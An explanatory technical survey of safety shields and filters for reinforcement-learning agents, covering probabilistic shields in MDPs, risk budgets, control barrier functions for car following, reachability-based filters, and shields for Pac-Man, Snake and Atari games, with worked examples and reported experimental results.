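Ideally, a shield would keep every policy's total risk within the limit and never interfere with a policy that already respects it. Absolute shields do both, but *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that probabilistic shields cannot always do so. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, the paper constructs a five-state environment in which no shield does both.

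The same argument applies to a drone. Suppose a gust carries it to the left or right of a tower with equal probability. Each side has a safe route and a shortcut with a 20% crash risk, and the limit for the whole flight is 10%. A policy that takes the shortcut only on the left, or only on the right, crashes on 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of flights, which is within the limit. A policy that takes it on both sides crashes on 20% of flights.

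When the drone is on the left and chooses the shortcut, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the right. Blocking the left shortcut interferes with the first policy, and blocking the right one interferes with the second. Allowing both lets the third policy exceed the limit.

Heck and colleagues therefore study shields that make an assumption about the paths the drone did not take. Their optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour there. It keeps a running total of the extra risk:

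$$\text{incurred risk}=\sum_k \Pr(\text{history up to step }k)\,\big(\text{risk of the choice}-\text{lowest risk available}\big).$$

The shield allows a choice if the total added risk stays within the limit minus the lowest risk achievable from the start. In the thought experiment, the first B adds 0.1 and uses up that allowance, so the shield blocks a second B. At the tower, the left shortcut adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the right shortcut adds the same amount on flights that go right. The shield allows both, so the total risk can reach 20%.

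The pessimistic shield assumes the riskiest behaviour on the other paths. When the drone is on the left, the shield still counts a 10% risk for the right shortcut, which leaves no allowable risk for the left one. It always keeps the risk within the limit, but in the experiments it was no more permissive than an absolute shield.

Between these extremes are shields that respect the limit but would break it if they allowed any further policy. At the tower, one such shield allows the shortcut only on the left. Another allows it with a probability of one half on each side. Heck and colleagues build approximations of such shields from records of the choices an agent has tried to make. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through the recorded choices one at a time, adding each to the allowed set only if the worst policy the enlarged set permits would still meet the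 limit. The order matters because adding a useless choice early can use up risk and leave too little for a useful one later.

An online version builds the shield while the agent runs. It blocks a new risky choice the first time and may allow it from the next episode onwards. Updating mid-episode would break the guarantee, because a flight to the left would add the left shortcut and a flight to the right would add the right one, each on the assumption that the other was still blocked.

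The researchers tested these shields on a corridor, a power-management task and two drone-delivery grids. The results below are for an agent that pursued reward without regard to safety on the smaller drone grid. Without a shield, it had a 24% chance of crashing. The "fixed-margin" shield is a variant of Jansen and colleagues' method that limits the difference between an action's risk and the safest action's risk, instead of their ratio.

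| Shield | Crash risk at a 5% limit | Choices allowed at a 5% limit | Crash risk at a 20% limit | Choices allowed at a 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 20.7% |
| Fixed-margin | 0.1% | 21.1% | 24.0% | 100% |
| Built online | 4.9% | 25.4% | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built from records | 5.0% | 25.9% | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built from records, without memory | 0% | 20.8% | 5.4% | 23.9% |

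At the 20% limit, the fixed-margin shield blocked nothing and let the agent exceed the limit. The shields with memory used most or all of the permitted risk and allowed far more choices than the absolute shield. But with an agent that moved at random on the same grid, the fixed-margin shield allowed 83.9% of choices at a crash risk of 5.2%, while the memory shield built from records allowed only 72.2%.

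Memory also makes the online shield slower. On this grid, it handled about 700 decisions a second, compared with 2,700 for the absolute shield, and needed some 430 megabytes of extra memory. Both speeds are ample for a drone that decides a few times a second. A greater obstacle is that the guarantee requires exact knowledge of the transition probabilities.

### Giving the agent a risk budget

The tower problem arises because the shield has no information about what the policy would do on the other side. One solution is to have the agent divide the permitted risk between the two sides in advance. This builds on *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduced a shield that acts on an enlarged environment whose states add safety information to the original ones. The method assumes that the probabilities relevant to safety are known.

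*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* builds on this idea and makes the budget explicit. Each state comes with a violation budget *y*, the probability of a violation still permitted from that point on. Along with its action, the agent assigns a budget *v*(*s'*) to every possible next state. If the probabilities are known and the agent picks a single action, the shield's condition is

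$$\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\le y.$$

No state may receive a budget below the lowest risk achievable from it, so a crash state always receives a budget of 1. At the tower, the drone starts with a budget of 0.1. It can assign 0.2 to the left and 0 to the right, which permits the shortcut only on the left. Or it can assign 0.1 to each side and take the shortcut half the time on either. In the thought experiment, taking B with a budget of 0.1 requires 0.1 × 1 + 0.9*v* ≤ 0.1, where *v* is the budget after surviving. So *v* must be 0, and the agent can only take A from then on.

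### When the strength of the wind is uncertain

Robust shielding is mainly for handling probabilities known only within a range. Suppose the chance of displacement in cell 4A is between 3% and 8%. The shield uses the worst value in the range for each action, so it counts flying north as an 8% risk. It applies the same worst-case rule to the budgets.

The method is provably sound, meaning that every policy that obeys the shield keeps the probability of a violation within the limit, whichever probabilities in the range are the true ones. It is also provably optimal in the sense that, for every policy that is safe across the whole range, some policy that obeys the shield earns at least as much reward, apart from an error that vanishes if the lowest risks are computed exactly. These guarantees don't contradict the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues, because the agent's division of the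 budget gives the shield the information it would otherwise lack.

The optimality guarantee doesn't cover policies that are safe in the real wind but not across the whole range of wind the shield allows for. For example, if the true chance of displacement is 3% but the range extends to 8%, the shield can rule out a route that would have been acceptable at 3%. If the shield uses a simplified model, the optimality proof also requires each sequence of simplified states and actions to correspond to only one real sequence.

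The ranges are estimated from samples. If the drone tries a move 50 times and the wind never displaces it, the observed frequency puts the risk at zero, as it did for the delivery robot after fifty lucky trips. A 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, runs from 0 to 7.1%. For 95% overall confidence that 1,000 transition probabilities all fall within their intervals, each interval has to be wider, and this one extends to 19%.

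The sampling guarantee therefore involves two probabilities. With at least 95% confidence, the ranges contain all the true values, in which case every policy that obeys the shield stays within the violation limit. In up to 5% of cases, misleading data could invalidate the shield. Samples alone can't show that an outcome is impossible, so the designers must know which transitions can occur or assume a minimum probability for any that do.

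The experiments covered two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. Shields based on ranges met the required safety level, and their rewards approached those of a shield with exact knowledge as the number of samples grew. With few samples they were too restrictive, and in one Pac-Man variant the ranges were at first too wide to compute a shield. Shields based on plain estimates often missed the safety level at small and moderate sample sizes.

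These tests are a weak check on the strictest limits, so the assurance comes mainly from the proof. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, and the researchers averaged over three random seeds, for 45 episodes in total. One of the rules had to hold with a probability of 99%, but if it held with a probability of only 95%, there would still be about a 10% chance (0.95⁴⁵) of seeing no violations in 45 episodes.

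### Learning the risk without a model

*ProSh* also gives the agent a risk budget, but it doesn't need a model of the environment. A neural network called a cost critic learns to estimate the lowest future cost that can follow each action. The budget limits the expected total cost (with later costs discounted) rather than the probability of a violation.

The shield acts on the agent's probabilities for its actions and mixes in a backup action when the expected cost is too high. Suppose the remaining budget is 10, the agent's proposal has an expected cost of 16, and the backup action has a cost of 4. Leaving discounting aside, the shield takes the backup action with probability

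$$\lambda=\frac{16-10}{16-4}=0.5,$$

which brings the expected cost down to 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 4 = 10.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the critic is. If the critic's largest error over all states and actions is Δ, the expected cost can exceed the starting budget by up to 2Δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for costs. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 allows an excess of 20, twice the limit of 10 used in several of the experiments. The excess shrinks to zero as the critic becomes exact, but neural networks aren't generally guaranteed to become exact, and the critic is likely to be least accurate early in training. The optimality proof covers only environments without randomness, so it doesn't apply to a drone in wind.

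ProSh did better in practice than this bound might suggest. Its developers compared it with five other algorithms on six simulated robot tasks, using three random seeds for each. On two tasks that limit a robot's speed, its average cost stayed below the cost limit throughout. On two that require circling inside a boundary, its average cost fell below the limit after a few training steps. On the two that involve reaching a goal among hazards, its cost could exceed the limit once variation between runs was included. TD3-Lagrangian, an algorithm with a self-adjusting penalty weight, exceeded the limit on all six tasks.

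PPO-Saute, the algorithm with the most consistent safety record, is a penalty method. It adds the remaining safety budget to the state and changes the reward accordingly, without blocking any action. It got the highest reward on one of the speed tasks but almost none on the two goal tasks.

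## Control barrier functions for a car that keeps its distance

A drone on a grid has a finite list of cells and moves, so a program can check them all. A car can be at any distance from the car in front and can drive at any speed, so its safety filter needs a formula instead of a list. A control barrier function is a function *h* of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

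$$\frac{dh}{dt}\;\ge\;-\alpha\,h,$$

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Far from the edge, *h* may fall quickly. As it shrinks, so does the permitted rate, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

Suppose the car in front drives at a steady 20 m/s, the gap *D* is 30 m, and the gap must never drop below 10 m. For now, the filter can set the car's own speed *v* directly. With *h* = *D* − 10, the gap changes at a rate of 20 − *v*, and the condition becomes a speed limit:

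$$v\;\le\;20+\alpha\,(D-10).$$

| Gap | Speed limit at α = 0.1 per second | Speed limit at α = 0.5 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 22 m/s | 30 m/s |
| 20 m | 21 m/s | 25 m/s |
| 12 m | 20.2 m/s | 21 m/s |
| 10 m | 20 m/s | 20 m/s |

If the policy proposes 25 m/s at a gap of 30 m, the filter cuts the speed to 22 m/s with α = 0.1 but allows 25 m/s with α = 0.5. With α = 0.5, the gap shrinks to 20 m after two seconds and the limit falls to 25 m/s. From then on, the filter slows the car. A car that drives exactly at the limit approaches a gap of 10 m exponentially and never quite reaches it.

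With α = 0, the car could never drive faster than 20 m/s, even 500 m behind the car ahead. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) criticises earlier barrier conditions of this type as too restrictive inside the safe set. With a very large α, the filter does not override the policy until the last moment. The filter updates the speed only at intervals, which also limits α. If it updates every three seconds, α = 0.5 allows 30 m/s at a gap of 30 m, and the gap is zero by the next update. The product of α and the interval must not exceed 1.

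### Why h must include the stopping distance

Real cars can't change speed instantly. With α = 0.5, the filter allows 30 m/s at a gap of 30 m, and the car then has to slow down by 5 m/s every second to stay under the falling limit. On a snow-covered road, the brakes may slow it by only 2 m/s every second. The car then needs five seconds to slow to 20 m/s, gains 25 m on the car in front in that time, and ends up 5 m behind it.

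The car speeding towards a cliff had the same problem, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes as the fundamental one in safety-critical control. Here *h* = *D* − 10 was still 20 when the car could no longer avoid the violation. A valid *h* subtracts the distance that the car will lose while braking:

$$h=D-10-\frac{(v-20)^2}{2b}\qquad\text{for } v>20,$$

where *b* is the strongest braking available. With *b* = 2 and a gap of 30 m, the safe set now ends at 28.9 m/s. Full braking keeps this *h* exactly constant, so at least one action always satisfies the condition. The control is now the acceleration *a*, and the barrier condition limits it to

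$$a\;\le\;b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v-20}-1\right).$$

At a speed of 25 m/s and a gap of 30 m, *h* is 13.75. The filter with α = 0.1 makes the car brake at 1.45 m/s² or harder, and the one with α = 0.5 lets it accelerate at up to 0.75 m/s².

The formula still assumes that the car in front holds its speed. If that car can also brake at 2 m/s², it can stop in 100 m, while a follower at 25 m/s needs 156 m. The follower must then keep a gap of 66 m, compared with 16 m behind a car that never brakes. At a gap of 30 m, the follower's top safe speed falls from 28.9 to 21.9 m/s.

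Ames and colleagues' cruise control allows for a braking car in front. It requires a gap of at least 1.8 seconds of travel at the car's own speed, which matches the "half the speedometer" rule of thumb (a gap in metres equal to half the speed in km/h). Ames and colleagues derive two versions of *h*. The "optimal" one accounts for the fact that the required gap shrinks as the car slows down. The "conservative" one ignores this, which makes the formula simpler and the safe set smaller. For a car at 22 m/s behind one at 10 m/s, both able to brake at a quarter of gravity, the optimal version requires a gap of 82 m and the conservative one 118 m.

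They tested the controller in a simulation that starts with the car 150 m behind a slower one. A first version without limits on force kept its distance but exceeded the acceleration and braking limits for passenger comfort. With those limits built into *h*, the car braked earlier and met every constraint. The optimal version followed more closely than the conservative one did. Braking limits can also change during a drive, for example when it starts to rain. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) adapts the barrier condition to limits that vary over time and applies the method to cruise control.

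### The quadratic program

At each step, the filter looks for the allowed action closest to the policy's proposal:

$$\min_{a}\;\lVert a-a_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h,\qquad a_{\min}\le a\le a_{\max}.$$

This is a quadratic program, an optimization problem with a squared objective and linear constraints. The barrier condition is linear in *a* if the action enters the equations of motion linearly, as force does for most vehicles and robots. Fast, reliable solvers exist for quadratic programs. With a single control, the filter only has to compare the policy's action with the limit. If the policy outputs 1 m/s² and the limit is 0.75, the car accelerates at 0.75. The quadratic program is more useful for a robot arm with seven joints and several obstacles, where the filter has to satisfy all the conditions at once.

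Sometimes no action satisfies all the constraints. Suppose the car enters the road at 30 m/s with a gap of 30 m, where *h* is −5. With α = 0.5, the safety condition requires braking at 2.5 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only 2. The program then has no solution and, like the tank's shield, needs a fallback. Ames and colleagues let the car miss its target speed but never relax the safety condition. Other designs add a slack variable to the safety condition, with a very large penalty, so that the filter brakes as hard as it can when it cannot meet the condition.

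The method takes little computation. Ames and colleagues give an explicit formula for the solution to a program with one goal, one barrier and no force limits, and evaluating it takes a few dozen arithmetic operations. They also report that the cruise controller ran in real time on an embedded processor in scaled-down cars.

### Learning behind the filter

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, combined such a filter with two standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG. The filter starts with a rough model of the system and learns the model's errors from data using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a best estimate and a margin of error for each state. The filter enforces the barrier condition for the worst value within that margin. As data accumulate,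 the margin shrinks and the filter becomes less restrictive.

Correcting actions does not by itself improve the policy. If the policy proposes to drive into an obstacle and the filter steers around it, an ordinary update makes small changes to the proposed collision course. Cheng and colleagues wanted the update to start from the safe course, so they trained a second neural network to reproduce the sum of all past corrections and added its output to the policy's proposal. The filter then has to correct only what is still unsafe. Storing the executed action in the learning record serves the same purpose.

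The first test was a pendulum that had to stay within 1 radian (57 degrees) of upright. The filter's model overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40%. With the filter, both algorithms kept the pendulum within the limit throughout training and quickly came close to the best policy. Without it, both violated the limit severely, and they reached a comparable policy more slowly and only some of the time. In a representative trial, the first filtered policy pushed the pendulum to the edge of the safe region, and the filter held it there. The last policy needed no correction. This suggests the policy had learned the filter's corrections, although the paper reports no test with the filter switched off.

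The second test simulated a line of five cars in congested traffic. The agent controlled the acceleration of the fourth car and had to save fuel. All the agents lost reward when a gap fell to 3 m or less, so the unfiltered ones had to learn safety from a penalty. The filter enforced a minimum gap of 2 m. Its model left out drag and had inaccurate assumptions about how the other drivers react.

| Algorithm | Safety | Learning |
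|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Collisions in almost all trials, even late in training | Sometimes as good as with the filter, usually worse |
| TRPO with filter | No violations | Faster, and higher reward |
| DDPG | Collisions in almost all trials | No good policy |
| DDPG with filter | No violations | No good policy, but better than without the filter |

In the last row, the car stayed safe even though the agent never learned to drive well. The comparison of learning speed is less clear, because only the filtered agents had a model of the road. The experiment also used only one penalty weight.

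Cheng and colleagues make what they call a significant assumption, that someone supplies a valid *h*. They use only functions that are linear in the state, so *h* cannot include the squared speed in the stopping distance. The car-following test hardly needed that term, because the simulation's stated limit on acceleration is ±100, about ten times gravity if the unit is m/s². Braking at that limit, a car closing at 10 m/s matches the speed of the car in front within half a metre. At 5 m/s², it needs 10 m, and a linear *h* that omits this distance could allow a collision.

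The guarantee also depends on the margin of error. A margin of two standard deviations contains the true value 95% of the time at any one state. Like the ranges for the wind, it would have to be wider to hold at every state the car visits.

### Reachability analysis and backup plans

The stopping distance of a car is easy to write down, but most systems have no such formula. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis computes *h* instead. Let *l*(*s*) be the current safety margin in state *s*, which is *D* − 10 for the car. The method finds

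$$V(s)=\max_{\text{controls}}\;\min_{t\ge 0}\;l(s_t),$$

the smallest future margin under the best possible control. If *V* is zero or more, some sequence of actions stays safe forever, and if it is negative, none does. The states with *V* ≥ 0 therefore form the largest possible safe set. Behind a car with a steady speed, the best control is full braking, and *V* is exactly the stopping-distance formula above.

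For other systems, a computer usually calculates *V* on a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, use the example of a race-track vehicle described by five variables: two for position and one each for heading, speed and turn rate. With 100 values per variable, the grid has 10 billion points and takes 40 gigabytes at four bytes per point. A sixth variable raises this to 4 terabytes. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, put the practical limit at six variables.

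A reachability filter usually works as a switch. It lets the policy act until the state reaches the edge of the safe set, then overrides it with the safest action. On the snowy road, the switch lets a car travel at a steady 25 m/s until the gap is 16 m and then brakes fully, whereas the barrier filter with α = 0.5 starts slowing the car at 26 m. Wang and colleagues describe the switch as the least restrictive option in principle, but a policy that keeps pushing towards the edge can make the controls jump back and forth, which engineers call chattering.

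A predictive filter with a backup plan checks each proposed action by simulation, so it doesn't need to compute the safe set in advance. At each step, it simulates the action followed by the plan, such as full braking. If the simulation ends in a state known to be safe, the filter accepts the action; otherwise it follows the plan. The filter therefore rejects actions that only a different plan could make safe. At 25 m/s, a plan that brakes at 2 m/s² needs a gap of about 16 m, and one that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 22.5 m, even if the car could brake harder. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs of this kind by the set of states in which each does not override the policy.

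Staying within the constraints doesn't ensure a smooth drive, since a car can weave from side to side without leaving its lane. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds conditions that make the car settle on its intended path, and demonstrates them on a driver-assistance task.

| Construction | What it needs in advance | How cautious it is | Computation |
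|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | A valid *h*, and a model in which the action enters linearly | Depends on *h* and α; slows the approach to the edge | A small quadratic program at each step |
| Reachability on a grid | A complete model with few variables | Finds the largest safe set, apart from grid error | Heavy, but only once; then a lookup at each step |
| Prediction with a backup plan | A model to simulate, a plan and a known safe end state | Accepts only what the plan can rescue | A simulation at each step |

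The evidence on computing time is mostly qualitative. Wang and colleagues say barrier functions take negligible computing time where the equations permit an explicit formula, and add that limits on the controls make the design harder. A predictive filter needs more computation per decision. Oh and colleagues tested one that simulates up to 100 steps ahead and runs a neural network at each step. A network of that size takes about 84,000 multiplications per run, so a full simulation needs about 8 million, plus the computation for the physics. An ordinary processor can easily handle the network's share at ten decisions a second.

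### Safe sets estimated from data

When a system has more than about six variables, or when no one can write down its equations, designers have to estimate the safe set. One way is to train a neural network to approximate *V* from simulations. This works with dozens of variables, but the network can be wrong about any particular state, so the filter loses its guarantee.

Another way is to use statistical bounds. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) look for a set in which the agent can remain for *N* steps with a probability of at least 1 − ε. If the agent is still in the set after *N* steps, the same guarantee applies for the next *N*. With *N* = 100 and ε = 1%, it can stay inside for 1,000 steps with a probability of at least 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

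The algorithm works backwards from the last step, like the drone's probabilistic shield, but it estimates each probability from recorded transitions and uses a lower bound instead of the best estimate. The designers have to list features, such as speed and gap, whose weighted sums give the transition probabilities, though the weights need not be known. They also have to provide an initial safe set and, for the proof, independent data for each of the *N* steps.

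The proof covers a single calculation for a set chosen in advance. In practice, the algorithm searches through many sets and repeats the search as new data arrive. If it tries 40 sets and each calculation has a 5% chance of error, two will be wrong on average. A search for large sets also tends to select those that errors make look safer than they are. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore describe the version that updates itself during learning as a practical template, which needs a separate argument before anyone can certify it.

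### Does a filter lower the best attainable reward?

Oh and colleagues answer this question with a theorem. They consider tasks in which the probability of failure must be exactly zero. Let Ω* be the largest set of states in which the agent can stay safe forever, and let *A*_safe(*s*) contain every action whose possible outcomes all lie in Ω*. A perfect filter φ leaves every action in *A*_safe(*s*) unchanged and replaces every other action with one from that set. The theorem has three parts:

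- Whatever the agent proposes during training, it never leaves Ω*.
- A learning algorithm that provably converges in ordinary MDPs also converges with the filter in place.
- A policy that is optimal with the filter earns as much, when it runs through the same filter, as the best policy that never fails.

The third part follows from a short argument. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the expected total reward after executing action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally from then on. Since the filter turns the full list of actions into exactly the list of safe ones,

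$$\max_{a\in A} Q\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big)=\max_{a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} Q(s,a).$$

Suppose the car can choose 20, 22 or 25 m/s, and only the first two are safe. If the filter changes 25 to 22, the agent's three proposals lead to only two speeds, and the better of these is also the best safe choice. The agent can find it without any information about the filter.

The comparison is with the best safe policy, so any reward that depends on taking risks is still lost, such as the extra 0.5 from the delivery robot's shortcut. Training must start inside Ω*, the environment and the filter must stay the same over time, and Ω* must not be empty. For the drone, Ω* is empty if dangerous wind blows along every route.

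Alshiekh and colleagues had already shown that a convergent algorithm finds the best policy a shield allows. Oh and colleagues add that this policy is also the best safe policy if the filter blocks only the actions it must block to ensure safety.

They tested the idea on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In one, a small car drives to a goal among pillars, and in the other, it circles as fast as possible inside a square wall. They trained a fallback policy and a neural approximation of *V*, and built two filters from them. The value filter relies on the network's estimate of *V*. The rollout filter simulates the fallback policy and checks that the car comes to a stop. They used both filters with the learning algorithm SAC, and compared them with SAC with episodes that end at the first violation and with CPO, an algorithm for constrained MDPs. They ran each method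 with five random seeds.

| Method | Violations while learning the task | Final reward: goal task | Final reward: circle task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with rollout filter | None | About equal to SAC | Highest, and fastest to converge |
| SAC with value filter | Some, but fewer than SAC or CPO | About equal to SAC | About equal to SAC |
| SAC without filter | More than with either filter | High | Lower than with the rollout filter |
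| CPO | More than with either filter | Equal to the others, but only after longer training | Below the rollout filter even after longer training |

The results fit the theorem but don't test it directly, because neither filter was perfect and the comparison was with other trained agents rather than the best safe policy, whose reward is unknown. The violation counts also exclude the fallback policy's training. That training took 2 million steps, twenty times the budget for the goal task, though it ran in a simulator, where crashes do no damage.

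The rollout filter has a clean record because this car is safe once it stops. On a busy road, a car that stops can be hit from behind. In Cheng and colleagues' five-car simulation, the agent's car sometimes had to accelerate to avoid the car behind it.

Most real filters are more cautious than the theorem requires. The resulting loss in reward is the difference between the best policy the filter allows and the best safe policy, and more training can't recover it.

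Barrier filters lose reward in two ways. First, they slow the car before it reaches the edge, and they do so earlier when α is smaller. In the original example, with speed as the control and a policy that always proposes 25 m/s, a perfect filter lets the gap shrink from 30 m to 11 m in 3.8 seconds. This takes 6.6 seconds with α = 0.5 and 30 seconds with α = 0.1. The delay matters if the reward depends on catching up quickly, but it may not reduce a reward for saving fuel.

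Second, a conservative *h* forbids some safe states. At 22 m/s behind a car at 10 m/s, the optimal function of Ames and colleagues allows a gap of 100 m, but the conservative one forbids it. An agent that has to pass through such a state to reach its goal would never get there.

Oh and colleagues recommend using the most permissive filter available, but when the safe set is estimated, a more permissive filter can also lead to violations. They tried several thresholds for their value filter and kept the one with the highest reward and the fewest violations. This search is easy in a simulator, but testing a threshold that is too permissive on a road could cause a collision.

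## Computing shields for Pac-Man and Atari games

The tank's shield took less than a second to compute because the game used to compute it had only 602 states. Video games have far more. In Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze, collects dots and runs from ghosts. On a board of 100 cells, one player and four ghosts have 100⁵, or 10 billion, combinations of positions. A shield that stores one bit for each of four moves in every combination takes up 5 gigabytes, and a fifth ghost raises that to 500 gigabytes. Each dot doubles the number of states because it is either there or gone, so 50 dots raise the 10 billion to about 10²⁵.

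The number of possibilities also grows exponentially when searching forwards from the current position. An Atari joystick allows 18 actions, so there are 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, ways to play the next five steps and about 3.6 trillion ways to play the next ten. Researchers have found several ways to check less, but most of them give up part of the exact shield's guarantee.

### Dropping the dots and splitting up the ghosts

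Dots can't harm Pac-Man, so the shield can ignore them without losing safety. In one maze that Jansen and colleagues used in 2018, leaving out the dots reduced the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹².

The model also needs to predict the ghosts' movements. The researchers counted how often each ghost took each turn in small mazes, given the player's rough position (near or far, north or south). The probabilities from these counts apply to any maze where the ghosts behave the same way.

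A trillion states is still too many to check at once, so they made four further cuts:

- The shield looks only ten steps ahead.
- It treats each decision as a separate problem, which includes only the states within reach in those ten steps.
- It ignores ghosts that are too far away to arrive in time.
- It calculates the risk from each ghost separately and then combines the results. If one ghost has a 10% chance of catching the player and another has 20%, the combined risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%.

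Calculating the risk from each ghost separately can understate the total risk. Suppose Pac-Man is in a corridor and a ghost is closing in from each end. He can escape the left ghost by running right and the right ghost by running left, so the calculated risk from each ghost is zero. The combined estimate is also zero, although he is trapped.

The results below come from the first 300 training games. The checks are runs of Storm, a program that calculates probabilities in an MDP.

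| Maze | Ghosts | Checks | Time on one processor core | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | 5,912 | 10 minutes | 4% | 84% |
| 17×6 | 2 | 5,841 | 18 minutes | 4% | 40% |
| 17×10 | 3 | 51,732 | 1 hour | 1% | 7% |
| 27×25 | 4 | 269,426 | 5.5 hours | 0% | 0% |

Both agents lost 500 points whenever a ghost caught them, so the unshielded agent was learning from a penalty. But it had little chance to learn, because training was short and its only inputs were the distance to the nearest dot and two warnings about nearby ghosts. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about what penalties can achieve with a better agent and more training.

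In the largest maze, the shielded agent won no games either, although the shield raised the average score from −129 to 340. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead is not enough to keep the player from being surrounded. The corridor problem may also have contributed.

A shield can also cover only the most dangerous places. In a simulated warehouse where forklifts share narrow aisles, the agent finished 16% of its runs successfully without a shield, 31% with a shield at the two crossings nearest the exit, and 71% with a shield at the nearest eight. Shielding more than eight crossings made little difference.

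These experiments help interpret the figure of billions of states in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The Pac-Man model has about a trillion states, but Storm solved many separate problems, each with about a million states and a ten-step horizon, instead of checking the whole model at once. The experiments therefore support the figure for shields assembled from short-horizon pieces, but they don't show that an exact shield with an unlimited horizon can be computed for a single game of that size.

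Checking every action in advance is still practical in small environments. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that calculates the risk of every action in every state and passes the result to the agent as a mask. The demonstrations use two small grid worlds, one with slippery ground beside lava and one with an opponent that tries to catch the agent.

### Computing the shield during play

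Most of the situations in a precomputed shield never come up in a given game. Online shielding calculates only the ones that are about to matter. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on a two-player version of Snake. Each player steers a snake through corridors to eat apples of its own colour, and loses by running into either snake's body. The players make decisions only at crossings, so the program can use the time in between:

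1. When the agent's snake enters a corridor, the program works out where the opponent could be by the time the snake reaches the next crossing, and how likely each position is.
2. For each exit from that crossing, it calculates the lowest achievable probability of a collision within the next *h* steps.
3. If the opponent makes a choice in the meantime, the program discards the outcomes that can no longer happen and updates the risks.
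4. At the crossing, the shield blocks every exit whose risk is above the threshold. If all of them are, it allows only the safest.

In 200 measured computations for each setting, those with a horizon of up to 17 steps never took more than a second. With a horizon of 20 steps, they took less than a second on average and about 3 seconds at worst. The time grows exponentially with the horizon, and close to 30 steps it averaged more than 10 seconds and reached minutes in the worst cases. Precomputing the Pac-Man shield took about six hours on a map of similar size, with a horizon of only ten steps.

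The length of the snakes hardly affected these times, even though the number of possible configurations grows exponentially with length. An online shield only has to examine the configurations within reach, so the total number matters much less.

However, the method sets no upper limit on the computing time of a single decision, so the snake may reach a crossing before the shield finishes computing. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend it only where the agent can wait, which is usually possible for a warehouse robot but not for a car at speed. The method is also poorly suited to games that require a decision at every step, because there is no time to compute between decisions and the number of possible futures grows faster.

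The finite horizon is another limitation, because the snake can still enter a place where every exit is risky. The researchers advise a horizon longer than the distance between neighbouring crossings, which makes this less likely but still possible.

In an experiment with a simple Q-learning agent and a horizon of 15, the shielded snake never lost a training game through a collision. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield still on. An agent that trained and played without a shield, and lost 100 points for each defeat, won 54. In most of the later experiments with neural networks, policies trained with a shield collided more often after it was removed than policies trained without one.

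### Looking ahead in an Atari emulator

The online shield for Snake still needs a written model of the game. Most Atari games have no such model, and the console's 128 bytes of memory have 2¹⁰²⁴ possible contents. But researchers run these games in an emulator, a program that imitates the console, and a shield can use the emulator as its model. The shield saves the current state, tries some moves and then restores the saved state.

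Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, wrote 42 safety rules for 31 games. Their software detects violations from the number of lives, the score and the colours of certain pixels. They call a rule shallow if a player can always avoid a violation by acting correctly in the last ten frames before it would occur. In Assault, for example, the player's gun overheats if it fires too often, but the player can prevent this by stopping just before it overheats.

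All six trained agents violated 24 of the rules, and only 4 rules held for every agent. The player loses a life for overheating the gun, just as for being shot, yet every agent in the study's full preprint broke the rule against overheating in at least one run. The agents had trained to maximise the game's score. Those with higher scores tended to be safer, but they could score highly without following every rule. The results show that an ordinary reward may not teach safe behaviour, but they don't cover penalties designed for these rules.

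The shield starts with the agent's preferred action and lets the agent play on in the emulator for a fixed number of steps. If no violation occurs, the agent takes that action in the real game. Otherwise, the shield rewinds the emulator and tries other sequences until it finds a safe one. The 1.9 million sequences for a five-step horizon are therefore a worst case, and the first attempt is often enough. If every sequence leads to a violation, the shield allows the agent's original action.

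With the shield on, every agent followed all the shallow rules, without any retraining. The harder rules were another matter. The preprint, which counts 43 rules instead of 42, gives results for two agents with a five-step horizon:

| Agent | Rules broken in every run, with and without the shield |
|---|---|
| DQN | 26 of 43 |
| IQN | 21 of 43 |

More computing power would not solve this problem in games like Bowling. One rule forbids missing all the pins, but the throw that causes the miss happens hundreds of frames earlier. Searching even 200 steps ahead could mean checking 10²⁵¹ action sequences.

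The emulator reproduces the game exactly, so this shield has no modelling error within its horizon, but it guarantees nothing beyond it. A robot has no emulator that reproduces its surroundings exactly. Giacobbe and colleagues added the shield after training, so the agents learned nothing from its corrections and would make the same mistakes without it.

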